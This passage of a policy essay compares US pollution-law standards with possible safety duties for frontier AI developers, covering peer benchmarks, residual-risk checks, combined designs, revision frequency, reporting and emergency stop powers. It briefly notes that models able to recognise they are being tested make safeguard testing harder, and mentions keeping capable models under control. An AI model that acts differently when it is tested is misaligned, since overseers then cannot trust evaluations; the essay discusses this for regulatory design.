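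The regulator would still need evidence that the higher level was attainable, as EPA did for tanneries. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable model under control, the regulator has no better practice to borrow.

A residual-risk check covers that case by testing whether the risk remaining after all the required safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce it or keep the model out of use. Amodei proposed such a test in June 2026. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that didn't meet high safety standards.

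As with vinyl chloride, the hard part is deciding how much risk is acceptable and estimating how much there is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk. This is harder when models can recognise that they are being tested.

A regulator would therefore be unwise to let a favourable result excuse a developer from the peer benchmark. It could use the check only to tighten requirements, as US water law uses its harm-based backstop. The check would sometimes miss a dangerous model, but the peer benchmark would still apply.

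The check would also need to come early. The models in the 2026 incidents were still being tested, so a check just before public release would have been too late. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses this by covering models that a company uses only internally.

### Combining the benchmarks

Congress never relied on one benchmark alone, and an AI law wouldn't have to either. Pollution law suggests three ways to combine them:

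| Design | Model in pollution law | Possible duty for AI developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor plus stricter limits | MACT | Adopt safeguards that several leaders use, plus the best developer's safeguards where the cost is reasonable | The regulator has to make two decisions in each review |
| Two deadlines | BPT, then BAT | Reach good existing practice soon and the best developer's level later | The later level may be out of date when it takes effect |
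| Stricter duties for new models | New-source standards | Match the best developer with each new model and the leaders' average with older ones | Someone has to decide when an updated model counts as new |

A regulator could set the floor in the first design without an average, by requiring any safeguard that at least two independent developers already used successfully. California's 1960 law on car exhausts used a similar test. Two users are better evidence of feasibility than one, and neither developer could set the rule alone. The regulator also wouldn't have to score safeguards numerically. But leaders might avoid becoming the second user of an expensive safeguard, so the regulator would still need the power to go beyond the floor.

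A cost comparison would fit best in the regulator's power to extend a safeguard to every developer. If only one developer used the safeguard, or it came from outside the industry, the regulator would weigh its cost before requiring it of everyone. The minimum standard would apply whether or not the comparison was finished, so arguments about how much a catastrophe would cost couldn't delay it.

Two deadlines would help developers that have few safeguards today, because they could start with well-understood measures and plan for stricter ones. Schuett and colleagues also favour a sequence, though theirs moves from general principles to specific rules. The six years that Congress planned between BPT and BAT would be far too long for AI, because a developer could train several generations of models in that time. A gap of a year or less would be more sensible. The regulator could also tie the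 stricter duty to a model's capability, so that it took effect when a developer trained a more dangerous model, whatever the date.

Holding new models to stricter duties than existing ones may work better than doing the same with factories. A power plant can run for decades, so a standard for new plants takes a long time to clean up an industry. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a duty that applied only to new models could soon cover most of the models people use. Developers would also know the rule before they began training. The D.C. Circuit treated new boilers more strictly for a similar reason, that their owners would know the rule in advance.

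But developers also improve existing models, and a developer could try to avoid the stricter duty by calling a major upgrade an update. Pollution law has the same problem with rebuilt boilers and incinerators. A definition based on capability would help, because a large improvement would count as a new model whatever the developer called it. Older downloadable models would remain a gap, since the developer can no longer add safeguards to copies that other people hold.

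A law could combine these designs by setting a floor for every frontier model, a stricter level for new ones and a short period to comply. But each addition gives the regulator more work, and EPA struggled to keep up with industries that change much more slowly.

All of these designs would need protection against decline, such as the rule against lowering the safety margin in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A legislature could add the test that Barkett and colleagues suggest, under which new safety evidence, but not a competitor's behaviour, is a reason to change a safeguard.

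### How often each benchmark would need revision

A rule about particular safeguards can go out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. By August 2026, less than three years later, the company considered it obsolete for models that could hack on their own, eWeek reports. EPA has eight years to review an air standard. If a regulator takes 18 months to write a rule and developers replace their models every six months, the safeguards in the rule will be three generations old when it takes effect. If the rule takes four years, as EPA's rule for magnetic tape factories did, they will be eight generations old.

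The benchmarks would age at different speeds. These estimates are inferences from how each one works:

- **Best performer:** It could change whenever the leader adopted a better safeguard, perhaps several times a year. Other developers need time to copy it, so the regulator might collect the changes and update the standard every six months.
- **Average of the best:** One developer's improvement would move it less, but the regulator would have to assess all the leaders at about the same time. A yearly calculation seems realistic.
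- **Practicable technology:** Each safeguard needs a new comparison when its cost falls or better evidence appears. This is the slowest to revise, because developers can dispute both sides of the comparison.
- **Residual-risk check:** It would have to happen for every major new model, and again if the model gained an important new ability.

Frequent revision gives the leader more reason to hold back. It can also leave developers with half-installed safeguards that the next version of the rule no longer requires. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues suggest would reduce this problem, since an instruction to isolate dangerous models during tests needs revising less often than a list of settings. But a principle is harder to enforce, and two developers may interpret it very differently.

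Regular reporting would let the regulator notice changes between revisions of the standard. Anthropic has proposed that the law require a risk report at least every six months, and a separate document whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds a major new capability. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and report important changes within four business days. Both proposals would give a regulator much more recent information than EPA usually has, though neither would tighten a standard automatically.

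Some dangers would appear too suddenly even for a six-month cycle. The group's blueprint therefore includes an emergency power to stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

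A regulator may also miss its own deadlines, as EPA often did. The air law's remedy is to set individual limits for each plant. An AI law could use a similar remedy, but would have to apply it much sooner. For example, if a yearly revision was three months late, the law could require each developer to show that its next model's safeguards matched the best current ones before using the model. Developers would then have less to gain from slowing the regulator down.
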